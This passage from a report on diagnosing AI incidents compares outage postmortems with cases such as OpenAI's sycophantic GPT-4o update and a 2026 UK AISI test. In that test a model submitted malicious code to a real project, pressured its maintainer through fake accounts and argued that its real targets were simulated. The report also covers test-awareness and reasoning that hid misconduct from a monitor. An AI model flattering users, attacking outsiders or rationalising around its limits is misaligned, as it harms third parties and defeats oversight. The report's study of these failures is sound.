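The companies identified the problem in about 50 minutes on average, less than half the time Cloudflare needed. With an average that low, at most 3.5% of their investigations can have lasted a day or more.

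A major ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024 was harder to diagnose. User complaints began to rise at about 17:30, and OpenAI started investigating at 17:56. It identified the problem at 20:39, released a fix ten minutes later and declared the incident over at 20:56. Diagnosis took two hours and 43 minutes of the three-hour response, so in this case it delayed mitigation. OpenAI published its postmortem about a week later.

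These figures probably make diagnosis look easier than it was. 205 of the 542 reports (38%) include the "identified" label, and the companies may have been more likely to use it when the answer came quickly. The companies also decide what counts as identified, which could mean only that engineers know which component is failing. Only 6.15% of the reports have a postmortem, so outsiders can seldom check what the engineers had identified.

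Nothing in the status pages suggests that visible AI outages are unusually hard to diagnose. The typical incident there lasted about an hour, compared with six to eight hours on Microsoft's inference platform. The most likely reason is that visible outages are more urgent. All but six of Microsoft's 156 incidents affected a single endpoint (one address through which customers reach a model), while a ChatGPT outage can affect millions of people and reach the news within hours.

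### No category for what a model learned

The Microsoft studies have a more serious limitation for anyone investigating a chatbot's behaviour, because neither list of causes includes what a model learned in training. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* attributes severe incidents to five causes: infrastructure (27.2%), configuration (24.5%), code bugs (21.5%), incorrect use by customers (14.1%) and mistakes by operators (12.7%). These total 100%, so any failure in the sample caused by what a model learned must have been counted under one of them.

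Some of the severe incidents may well have come from what a model had learned. In 14.5% of the severe incidents, the service returned invalid output without an error. In 10.7%, it gave poor or irrelevant answers, sometimes to simple prompts. In the other 3.8%, a filter for harmful content let bad material through or blocked something harmless. Ordinary faults can explain part of this, since a worn-out processor can make a model produce gibberish. But engineers also sometimes ended incidents by advising customers to reword their prompts or switch to a more stable model. If a model had learned to respond badly to a reasonable prompt, engineers might have recorded the customer's prompt as the cause.

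The selection rules could also have removed learned failures. The researchers examined causes only for incidents that engineers had mitigated or resolved and that had a detailed root cause analysis. If engineers had spent weeks on a model's strange behaviour without explaining it, that incident probably would not have qualified. The gap of 1.7 times is therefore mostly between ordinary faults in young AI services and ordinary faults in more mature services. It might justify giving a developer somewhat longer to explain a crash in a new product, but it is not evidence about how long a learned failure takes to diagnose.

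The 156 inference incidents are even less relevant to that question. Ranganathan and colleagues list an error code for each, most often the general code for a server failure. When a chatbot invents a refund policy, the server returns a success code, so the sample would not have included such a failure.

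## Wrong output without an error at Meta and Anthropic

If AI failures that raise no error take a long time to explain, the reason may be that machine-learning models are hard to understand. It may also be that, without an error, engineers start late and don't know where to look. Cloudflare's engineers, by contrast, had an error code on every failed page and an automated test that detected the failure within minutes.

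Two cases of silent faults help distinguish these explanations. A defective processor at Meta got ordinary arithmetic wrong, with no model involved. Three bugs in the software and settings around Anthropic's Claude models made their answers worse, although the models had not changed.

### A processor that lost files

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar et al., 2021) describes a failure at Facebook, now Meta. The company stores many files compressed and decompresses them on request. A program calculates each file's size before decompressing it and skips any file whose size is zero. On one machine, the calculation sometimes gave zero for files that were not empty. The program skipped these files without raising an error, so they went missing from a database. Eventually, the system that searches the data reported a critical loss.

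The cause was silent data corruption, in which a chip computes a wrong result and leaves no trace in the error logs. Memory often has circuitry that catches such mistakes, but many parts of a processor don't.

The failure was hard to reproduce because the same job failed only occasionally when run on a cluster of machines. Suppose a job uses 100 machines picked at random from 100,000. A single defective machine would be in one run in a thousand, so an engineer who repeated a failed job would almost always see it succeed.

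Several teams logged every step in detail on all the machines involved and traced the problem to one machine, whose own system logs showed no errors. They then reproduced the failure on that machine alone, but it was still intermittent because the program ran several calculations in parallel. When they made the program run one calculation at a time, the failure became consistent for certain numbers on core 59, one of the processor's calculating units. That core always gave 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1<sup>53</sup>, which should be 156, although it correctly gave 142 for 1.1<sup>52</sup>.

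The engineers then looked for the faulty instruction inside the processor. They extracted the 430,000 lines of machine instructions that the program ran and cut them to 60 lines that still produced the error. They found more defective machines with this short test.

Dixit and colleagues don't report how long this took. They write that such errors can require months of engineering time, but that could mean several people working for a few weeks. The case is therefore good evidence of why a silent fault is hard to trace, but weaker evidence of how many days it takes. The engineers could also have mitigated the fault well before they fully diagnosed it, by taking the machine out of use as soon as they had identified it.

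### Silent corruption in AI training

Meta's engineers now find such defects in about one in a thousand devices, much more often than the old estimate of one in a million, and Meta attributes the higher rate to denser chips (Meta, 2025). One of its testing programs covers all its machines every 45 to 60 days, so a chip that becomes defective at a random moment would wait three to four weeks on average for its next test, and might pass it even with the defect. Another program runs very short tests alongside normal work and covers the machines within days.

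Meta also describes two ways the same kind of defect can disrupt the training of an AI model. In the first, the wrong calculation produces a value that is not a valid number, which spreads through later calculations until training halts. In the second, the wrong value looks plausible, so the other chips accept it and training appears to continue, but the model stops improving. According to Meta, engineers may need weeks or months to observe the effects. Both cases involve machine learning, so the extra delay in the second must come from the missing error. When training halts, engineers at least know to look for a faulty chip, although the invalid number can still be hard to trace to one chip among thousands.

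*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, often spent days or weeks looking for a software bug when the cause was a defective GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training. In one case they restarted training repeatedly from the same saved point. The model's error rose sharply in two runs but not in the next two, and in later runs it rose at different points. A software bug would normally cause the rise at the same point each time, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware.

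ByteDance then built a tool that removes the randomness from training and repeats the suspicious step on two groups of machines. The results should match exactly, so a single mismatch shows that something is wrong. Zheng and colleagues report that the tool cut diagnosis time from days to under an hour and had dealt with 40 incidents. Diagnosis can't be that fast for every defective chip, because the rarest errors appeared in only one in 100 million repetitions. The tool is still a large improvement on the usual stress tests, which missed more than 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs.

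These incidents are rare for any one chip but fairly frequent for a large developer. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, which describes a tool for detecting them during training, reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would have one about every five days. According to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), silent corruption and other numerical problems caused only 5.5% of the interruptions to a training job on about 32,000 GPUs, but engineers often had to investigate them manually.

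### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three separate bugs. Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are models of different sizes in the Claude family.

| Bug | Onset | Requests affected | First fix for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | 4 September |
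| Corrupted output | 25 August | Unknown share of Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 requests | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet 4) |
| Faulty word selection | 25 or 26 August | Unknown share of Haiku 3.5 requests, and probably some for Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

The routing bug sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. It affected few people until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers misrouted many more requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. The fix reached all of Anthropic's own servers on 16 September and Amazon's cloud service on 18 September.

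The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A model writes by repeatedly estimating the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing one. The setting occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or code might contain an obvious mistake.

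The word-selection bug also affected TPUs. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the system sometimes discarded the most likely token, and added a workaround. In August 2025 they found one cause, a mismatch in how precisely different steps stored numbers. They fixed it and removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. But their diagnosis was incomplete. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, and removing it exposed users to that bug. The method could return completely wrong results, depending on how many requests the chips were handling together and how Anthropic had configured the model.

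### What took Anthropic so long

The first fix for the routing bug came 30 days after the bug appeared, but Anthropic's engineers began investigating only in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. They had found the earlier complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback. The fix came six days after complaints jumped on 29 August. In *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices to customers, Anthropic wrote on 12 September that it had identified the root causes of the reported problems. That was 38 days after the first bug appeared and two weeks after the jump in complaints.

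It therefore matters a lot whether the early complaints count as detection. Some users had noticed a real problem, but nobody could yet tell their complaints from the ordinary kind. Willison (2025), a programmer, remarks in the blog post *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. A company that fully investigated every complaint would waste a lot of effort.

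Anthropic attributes the delay partly to its evaluations (sets of test questions and tasks), which missed the decline in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations.

The symptoms also looked like random variation, because each bug had different effects at different rates on different hardware, and many users still got normal answers. The word-selection bug was especially confusing because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Its behaviour changed with the calculations before and after it, and with whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

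Anthropic's privacy rules made the search harder. They limit when engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it kept engineers from examining many of the failed answers they needed. The company was also slow to connect the complaints with its own changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected the traffic change made that day.

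Anthropic sometimes mitigated a problem before it finished investigating. According to the notice that Willison quotes, the decline in Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours, until Anthropic reversed a software update on 28 August. But the corrupted output continued in Sonnet 4 for another five days. Anthropic first reversed the word-selection change only for Haiku 3.5, then for Opus 3 eight days later when users reported matching symptoms. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it never reproduced the bug there.

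InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a software engineer who was struck by Anthropic's apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check one small component. A unit test could have compared the approximate method with an exact one and flagged any difference, without anyone having to judge whether Claude's answers had become worse. His criticism is reasonable, but the test would have caught the bug only if it had covered the conditions that triggered it.

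### How many answers it takes to see a difference

Some of the delay follows from simple statistics. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are normally bad and a fault raises this to 2%. An investigator compares a group of answers from before the fault with a group from after it. The number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

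where *p*₁ is the normal rate of bad answers and *p*₂ is the rate with the fault. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that if nothing has changed, the investigator will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that if the rate really has risen to *p*₂, the investigator will detect the rise 80% of the time.

For failure rates of 1% and 2%, the part in square brackets is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295. Dividing by 0.01² gives 295, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 2,300 answers per group. For 0.1% and 0.2%, the formula gives about 23,500 answers per group. Rarer failures need larger samples, even when the fault doubles the rate each time.

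Anthropic's routing bug was probably much harder to see than either example, at least at first. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the misdirected requests got bad answers, so we will assume that 10% did, compared with 1% of correctly routed requests.

| What the investigator compares | Rates of bad answers | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| All requests before the bug and after 5 August (0.8% misdirected) | 1% and 1.07% | About 310,000 |
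| All requests before the bug and in the worst hour (16% misdirected) | 1% and 2.44% | About 1,300 |
| Correctly directed and misdirected requests | 1% and 10% | About 100 |

Under these assumptions, even a carefully run evaluation of ordinary size would not have detected the bug in early August. By 31 August a moderately large one could have, if its test questions went through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users, which would also avoid the need to read private conversations.

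The last row of the table shows how much a good hypothesis helps. An investigator who already suspected the routing could have found the problem by sorting the answers by server, with about 100 from each group. But someone who sorts the same answers in 20 different ways should expect about one false alarm at the 5% level, so any pattern found this way needs checking against new answers.

Real investigations often need more data than the formula gives. The formula is valid only if answers are independent, but misdirected messages came in clusters because follow-ups tended to go to the same server. It also requires each answer to be graded correctly. If an automated grader marks 5% of good answers as bad, the rates of 1% and 2% become 5.95% and 6.9%, and the number of answers needed rises from 2,300 to about 10,500. Grading that many may not cost much, but the extra noise can still hide a small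 decline.

### Three more changes in 2026

Anthropic had a similar episode the following spring despite better evaluations. In April 2026, its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again attributed complaints to three overlapping changes. In one, on 4 March, Anthropic deliberately reduced how much Claude Code reasoned by default, which made it faster but noticeably less capable. Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April.

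A bug followed on 26 March. When a user returned to a session after an hour away, Claude Code was supposed to delete its old reasoning once, to save money. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later step and lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for Anthropic's staff to reproduce. They took more than a week to discover and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after it began.

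The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction telling Claude to keep its answers short. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader evaluation later found a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. By the formula above, detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77% would require about 2,900 tasks per group, though testing both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number.

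AI tools may shorten some of these searches. When Anthropic later gave its Opus 4.7 model the faulty change and the surrounding code, the model found the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, though the older Opus 4.6 did not. But the engineers already knew which change to examine, and finding that change is often the hard part.

### With and without a learned model

The faulty processor at Meta and the bugs at Anthropic suggest that diagnosis is slow largely when there is no error signal. All were discrete faults, and nobody had to explain what a model had learned. Yet Anthropic took weeks to explain its bugs after they began, and Dixit and colleagues write of months of engineering work for defects like the one they traced. People are more likely to write about difficult cases, so these durations may not be typical. But they show that a discrete fault can take weeks or longer to explain when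 it produces no error signal, whether or not a model is involved.

Machine learning probably makes these faults harder to diagnose. Once engineers had isolated the calculation that triggered the error, Core 59 repeated the same wrong answer, so a single example could prove that the core was faulty. A chatbot's answers vary even when everything works, and a wrong one may look reasonable.

Detecting a decline also doesn't guarantee a quick diagnosis. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a bug in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, that cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model by nearly 30% on a standard test. A few dozen questions would be enough to detect a drop that large, but the developers couldn't tell from the score where in the program the fault was, and they spent months pursuing wrong explanations. The program was misusing a feature that limits how far back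 in the text some parts of the model can look.

Gu and colleagues studied 70 silent errors that developers of vLLM and a similar program had resolved. In about half, the developers compared the faulty program with another one running the same model. Their tool, Ekka, automates this by looking for the first place where the two programs' intermediate results clearly diverge. On a set of real errors, Ekka's first attempt found the right component 80% of the time, at an average cost of about $30 per case.

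ByteDance's tool works in much the same way. Anthropic's engineers also found that their test of the word-selection bug gave the right result on an ordinary processor. In all these cases, engineers had a correct result to compare with the wrong one. A learned failure may have no such reference, because two healthy programs running the same model should both reproduce the bad behaviour.

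## Failures with no single bug at OpenAI and in a UK government test

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, and withdrew it within a week. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's Claude models attacked a real software project during a British government test, and investigators published their findings almost three months later. Both models were running as their developers had trained them. Investigators learned much about when the bad behaviour occurred, but had only theories about what in the training had caused it.

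### Five days from release to rollback

AI researchers call a model sycophantic when its answers are aimed at pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good advice. The update affected GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

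| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The update reaches all users |
| 26–27 April | Staff monitor user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday they conclude that the behaviour is wrong |
| Late on 27 April | They change ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the problem |
| 28 April | They begin a rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
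| 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first explanation |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second explanation |

OpenAI gives no date for the first complaints, but detection took at most about three days from the start of the release. Mitigation began the same Sunday, with new wording in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The rollback finished about five days after onset. To take these steps, staff needed to know that the flattery had arrived with the update, but not why the model had started doing it. They could roll back because they still had the earlier model.

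### An explanation that became less certain

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model had become overly supportive "as a result". Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin".

According to the second post, OpenAI makes such an update by taking a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text and training it on examples of ideal answers. Engineers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

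OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The company called this an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

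OpenAI's explanation grew more detailed and less certain in three days, which is to its credit, given how Microsoft had presented its crash dump theory about the stolen key. Willison was much happier with the second post and compared it to a good outage postmortem. Such a postmortem would usually describe a test that confirmed the cause, though, and neither of OpenAI's posts mentions retraining the model with one of the changes left out. The rollback established that something in the update had caused the flattery, but it could not show which part because it removed every part at once.

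### Why OpenAI's tests passed

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and its evaluations generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it.

The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had rewarded the model for earning good ratings. The model was therefore likely to do well in these tests even if its answers had not improved, which makes the result less reassuring.

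Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though their concerns were more about tone and style. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its required pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The lack of a sycophancy test also weakens the diagnosis. OpenAI tries out many small adjustments separately before combining them, and it wrote that each change in this update had looked beneficial individually. But if those trials didn't measure sycophancy, they can't show that each change was harmless. One change might have caused most of the problem. If OpenAI had kept the models from the separate trials, it could have started by measuring how much each one flattered people, which would have taken little work.

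### Bisection and its limits

Engineers who suspect a recent change often find it by bisection. Suppose a program worked last month, fails now, and has had 1,000 changes in between. An engineer tests the version with only the first 500 changes. If it fails, the bad change is among those 500; otherwise, it is among the rest. Each test halves the number of candidates, so about ten tests are enough. At five minutes per test, the search takes less than an hour.

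Bisection assumes that one change caused the failure, but training changes may interact. OpenAI named three areas of change "among others", so a hypothetical update might contain five changes that each slightly weaken the main reward signal. In this example, flattery becomes obvious once any three are present.

| Changes included | Number of combinations | Obvious flattery? |
|---|---|---|
| None (the old model) | 1 | No |
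| One | 5 | No |
| Two | 10 | No |
| Three | 10 | Yes |
| Four | 5 | Yes |
| All five (the released update) | 1 | Yes |

If the developer tests each change separately, it finds nothing wrong. If it removes any one change from the full update, the model still flatters people, so this test doesn't identify a cause either. Bisection gives a misleading answer, because if engineers add the changes in a fixed order, it picks out whichever comes third, and in a different order it would pick out another. No single change caused the flattery in this example, but the developer could accurately report that too many changes had pushed the model toward it.

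The five changes can be combined in 32 ways. The developer already has models for two of these combinations, the old model and the released one, but each of the other 30 may need its own training run, followed by enough graded answers to measure the rate of flattery. If each run took two days, doing them one after another would take two months, while doing them all at once would take two days and 30 times the computing power. Training is also partly random, so careful engineers would repeat each run.

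The developer could test only a well-chosen half of the combinations if the changes interacted only in pairs, but that isn't true in the example above, and nobody would know it in advance. The developer could also experiment on a smaller model, though it might behave differently. Such interactions have been observed in practice. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that training data with little effect alone can change a small model's behaviour when harmless data is added.

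### The UK test and its 87-day inquiry

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it gave several models hacking challenges on simulated networks, with internet access deliberately on and the usual cyber safeguards off. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code, though no real-world harm resulted.

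According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed the incident on 28 July, when it saw unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems. The institute has since stopped allowing internet access in such tests, a change that did not require explaining the model's conduct.

The explanation came 87 days after detection. When the institute went public on 4 August, a week after detection, its researchers were not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic was still analysing the incident on 31 August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute and Anthropic published their findings on 23 October.

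An ordinary configuration error may have contributed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the instructions for some challenges mistakenly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in seven of its ten runs with these instructions. The institute could correct the instructions, but the error doesn't explain why a model that couldn't solve a puzzle would attack a stranger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the model's 43 runs.

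### Replaying the attack with different information

During the test, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. One natural explanation for the attack was that the model mistakenly believed they were. If so, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack.

To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident from just before the model submitted the malicious code. A model can hold only a limited amount of text, so on long tasks it periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers edited this summary to make it look as if the model had learned something earlier in the task. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program imitated the internet's responses so that nothing reached a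 real person. In separate runs, they asked the model direct questions about its target.

The researchers first replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "personas", and then added up to 16 clarifications. Some removed details that the model had cited as signs of a simulation, and others stated outright that the maintainer was not an authorised target or that the attack would affect real people. The researchers tested nine numbers of clarifications, from none to all 16, with 25 runs of Mythos 5 for each.

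The clarifications made no difference to the attack rate. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued in every run. When the researchers added a section that described the maintainers as real outsiders and prohibited attacks on them, the model continued in only three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate with that section could be from about 3% to 31%, but chance can't plausibly explain a drop this large.

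Clarifying the facts did change the model's answers to questions. With about four clarifications in place, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. But when the researchers let it carry on with the task in the same situation, it still attacked. Only an explicit order had much effect on what it did.

The replays begin after Mythos 5 had already opened an account and taken its first steps against the maintainer, so they tested only what would stop an attack in progress. The same facts might have helped more earlier. XenoSpectrum summarises one of the October findings similarly, saying that recognising the harm early made attacks less common, but that the models almost never stopped once an attack had begun.

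### What the replays ruled out

Mythos 5 had plenty of information in the later replays, so a lack of information alone does not explain why it attacked. Its own misleading summary does not explain it either, because the researchers had corrected the wording in every replay.

In the runs with all 16 clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues asked about the maintainer after every turn, and Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated. To check whether new evidence could explain this shift, they had another model, Claude Opus 5, review what Mythos 5 had found during the runs. In 18 of 25 runs, the new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the test. It was neutral in six and supported a link in one.

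Mythos 5's written reasoning raised the possibility that the replay was fake in only 9% of runs, so there is little written evidence that the model had worked out that attacking would hurt nobody.

Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the maintainer's project that contained instructions for Anthropic's coding tool. It often inferred from this file that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% of its answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June of that year.

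All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the attack continue, a pattern that is hard to explain as random error. The researchers describe it as a form of "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model favoured conclusions that would let it finish the task. However, the count may exaggerate the difference between models, because the researchers drew up their list from arguments they had already seen, and Mythos 5 had used all but one of them.

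The researchers got a similar result in a different experiment, in which they told several models to investigate and report whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 concluded every time that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models often concluded the opposite. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an inquiry into four other incidents, also describes Mythos 5's reasoning as biased towards treating its targets as simulated. The bias was therefore not limited to one transcript or to the institute's simulator.

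### Relying on the model's own words

Most of the evidence for motivated reasoning is text the model produced, either as written reasoning or in answer to questions. A server log records what a program did even if the program was faulty, but a model's written reasoning comes from the same training as the misconduct and may not reflect what determined its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily verify this reasoning, though they found it indispensable.

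Small changes to a question can change the finding. When the researchers asked whether the attack would harm real people, six of seven models often attacked in situations where they had said it would. Only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the question was whether the maintainer was real.

A model's bad reasoning can also hide its misconduct from anyone who relies on that reasoning. In another of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor, which reviews transcripts, would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable. An investigator who read only the reasoning could make the same mistake. The attack rates in the replays are stronger evidence than the reasoning because they are based on what the model did.

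### Newer models attacked less, for uncertain reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented hacking challenges to see how common such attacks were. Each model completed between 200 and 500 runs.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given in runs where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
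| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The rates in the table can mislead on their own. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical difficulties, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because most of its runs hit a length limit and ended early.

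The rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. At least two things had changed, so the cause is less clear than if an engineer had replaced one file and errors had dropped that much. The newer Claude models attacked less, but the possibility of an alignment test, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, also came up much more often in their reasoning. It came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while the institute can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. Both may be true, and separating them would require tests that the models can't recognise.

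By contrast, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its rate of 32% might be higher than it would be on a real network. Its attacks still broke its instructions, whether or not the network was simulated.

### Three meanings of "diagnosis"

Engineers have diagnosed an outage once they have evidence for its trigger and mechanism. The "cause" of a learned failure could mean at least three different things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

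| What investigators look for | Evidence that would establish it | GPT-4o's flattery | Mythos 5's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condition that changes the rate | Changing the condition and measuring the behaviour again | The April update, confirmed by the rollback | An explicit instruction not to attack, confirmed by replays |
| A training cause | Retraining without the suspected ingredient | Several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, an "early assessment" | Training that favours finishing tasks, a hypothesis |
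| An internal mechanism | Altering part of the model's computation and seeing the behaviour change | Not part of OpenAI's explanation | Not part of the institute's report |

By the standard for outages, neither failure had a diagnosis when the explanations came out. Whether that matters depends on how the explanation will be used. OpenAI needed only the information in the first row to protect its users. From the same row, people who deploy Mythos 5 can learn to state limits as explicit prohibitions and not to rely on the model to infer them, although an instruction that failed in three of 25 runs is a weak safeguard. A developer that wants to keep the behaviour out of its next model needs to know what in training caused it.

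The institute hypothesises that training may have favoured models whose reasoning arrives at convenient conclusions, because such models complete more tasks. This fits the results, but Järviniemi and colleagues call their evidence relatively indirect and say they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model. Outsiders can't run the experiment that would settle the question without access to the training process. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is also reviewing the incident. Its initial agreement to investigate Anthropic's other incidents runs for eight weeks and can be extended, which suggests that nobody expected an answer within days.

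### What tracing can deliver, and at what cost

Replays take the fewest resources of these methods. The institute's two main experiments included more than 5,000 simulated runs, about 2,250 based on the incident and 3,300 in the invented challenges, and none required training a model. Such runs can also be done in parallel. The institute doesn't say how much of its 87 days it spent running experiments rather than on other work, such as building the simulator and agreeing with Anthropic on who could see the full transcripts.

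Developers can also search their records to learn how widespread a behaviour is. For its September inquiry, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found nothing of similar severity beyond the four incidents Anthropic already knew about. An earlier, quicker scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four, which dated from January and came to light only in August. A search like this can show where a behaviour occurred, but developers still need experiments to find out why.

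Linking a behaviour to particular training data is harder, though it doesn't always require retraining. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) identified patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and used them to flag training examples likely to strengthen those traits. They worked with small open models and ordinary training examples. OpenAI suspected a shift in the balance between reward signals, which such a method might miss because no particular example need be at fault.

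Studying a model's internals can be more precise, but it takes a lot of expert time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the steps a Claude model took to reach particular answers. Their method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic estimated at the time that a person needed a few hours to understand the results, even for prompts of a few dozen words. Newer tools are probably faster, but the record of an agent's work on a long hacking challenge is thousands of times longer than those prompts.

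One experiment suggests that investigators with full access to a model can sometimes explain a learned failure within days. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and gave four teams three days to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, failed. This was easier than diagnosing GPT-4o or Mythos 5, because the experimenters had planted a single aim and could check the answer. The institute's researchers had Mythos 5's full written reasoning, but not the details of its training.

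## What investigators knew when reporting deadlines fell

Deadlines for reporting data breaches and AI incidents mostly fall between one and 15 days after an organisation learns of the problem. Cloudflare published the cause of its outage within three days of detecting it. Judging by their published accounts, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute had at best a theory by that point in their own incidents, and Microsoft's was wrong. None of the main rules requires a finished diagnosis in the first report, though, and some never require one.

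### Deadlines in Europe and the United States

Two of the six main rules cover breaches. They are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is the EU's privacy law, and NIS2, an EU directive on the cybersecurity of important services such as energy, hospitals and cloud computing. The other four cover AI.

| Rule | First report due | What starts the clock | Explanation of the cause | Status in December 2026 |
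|---|---|---|---|---|
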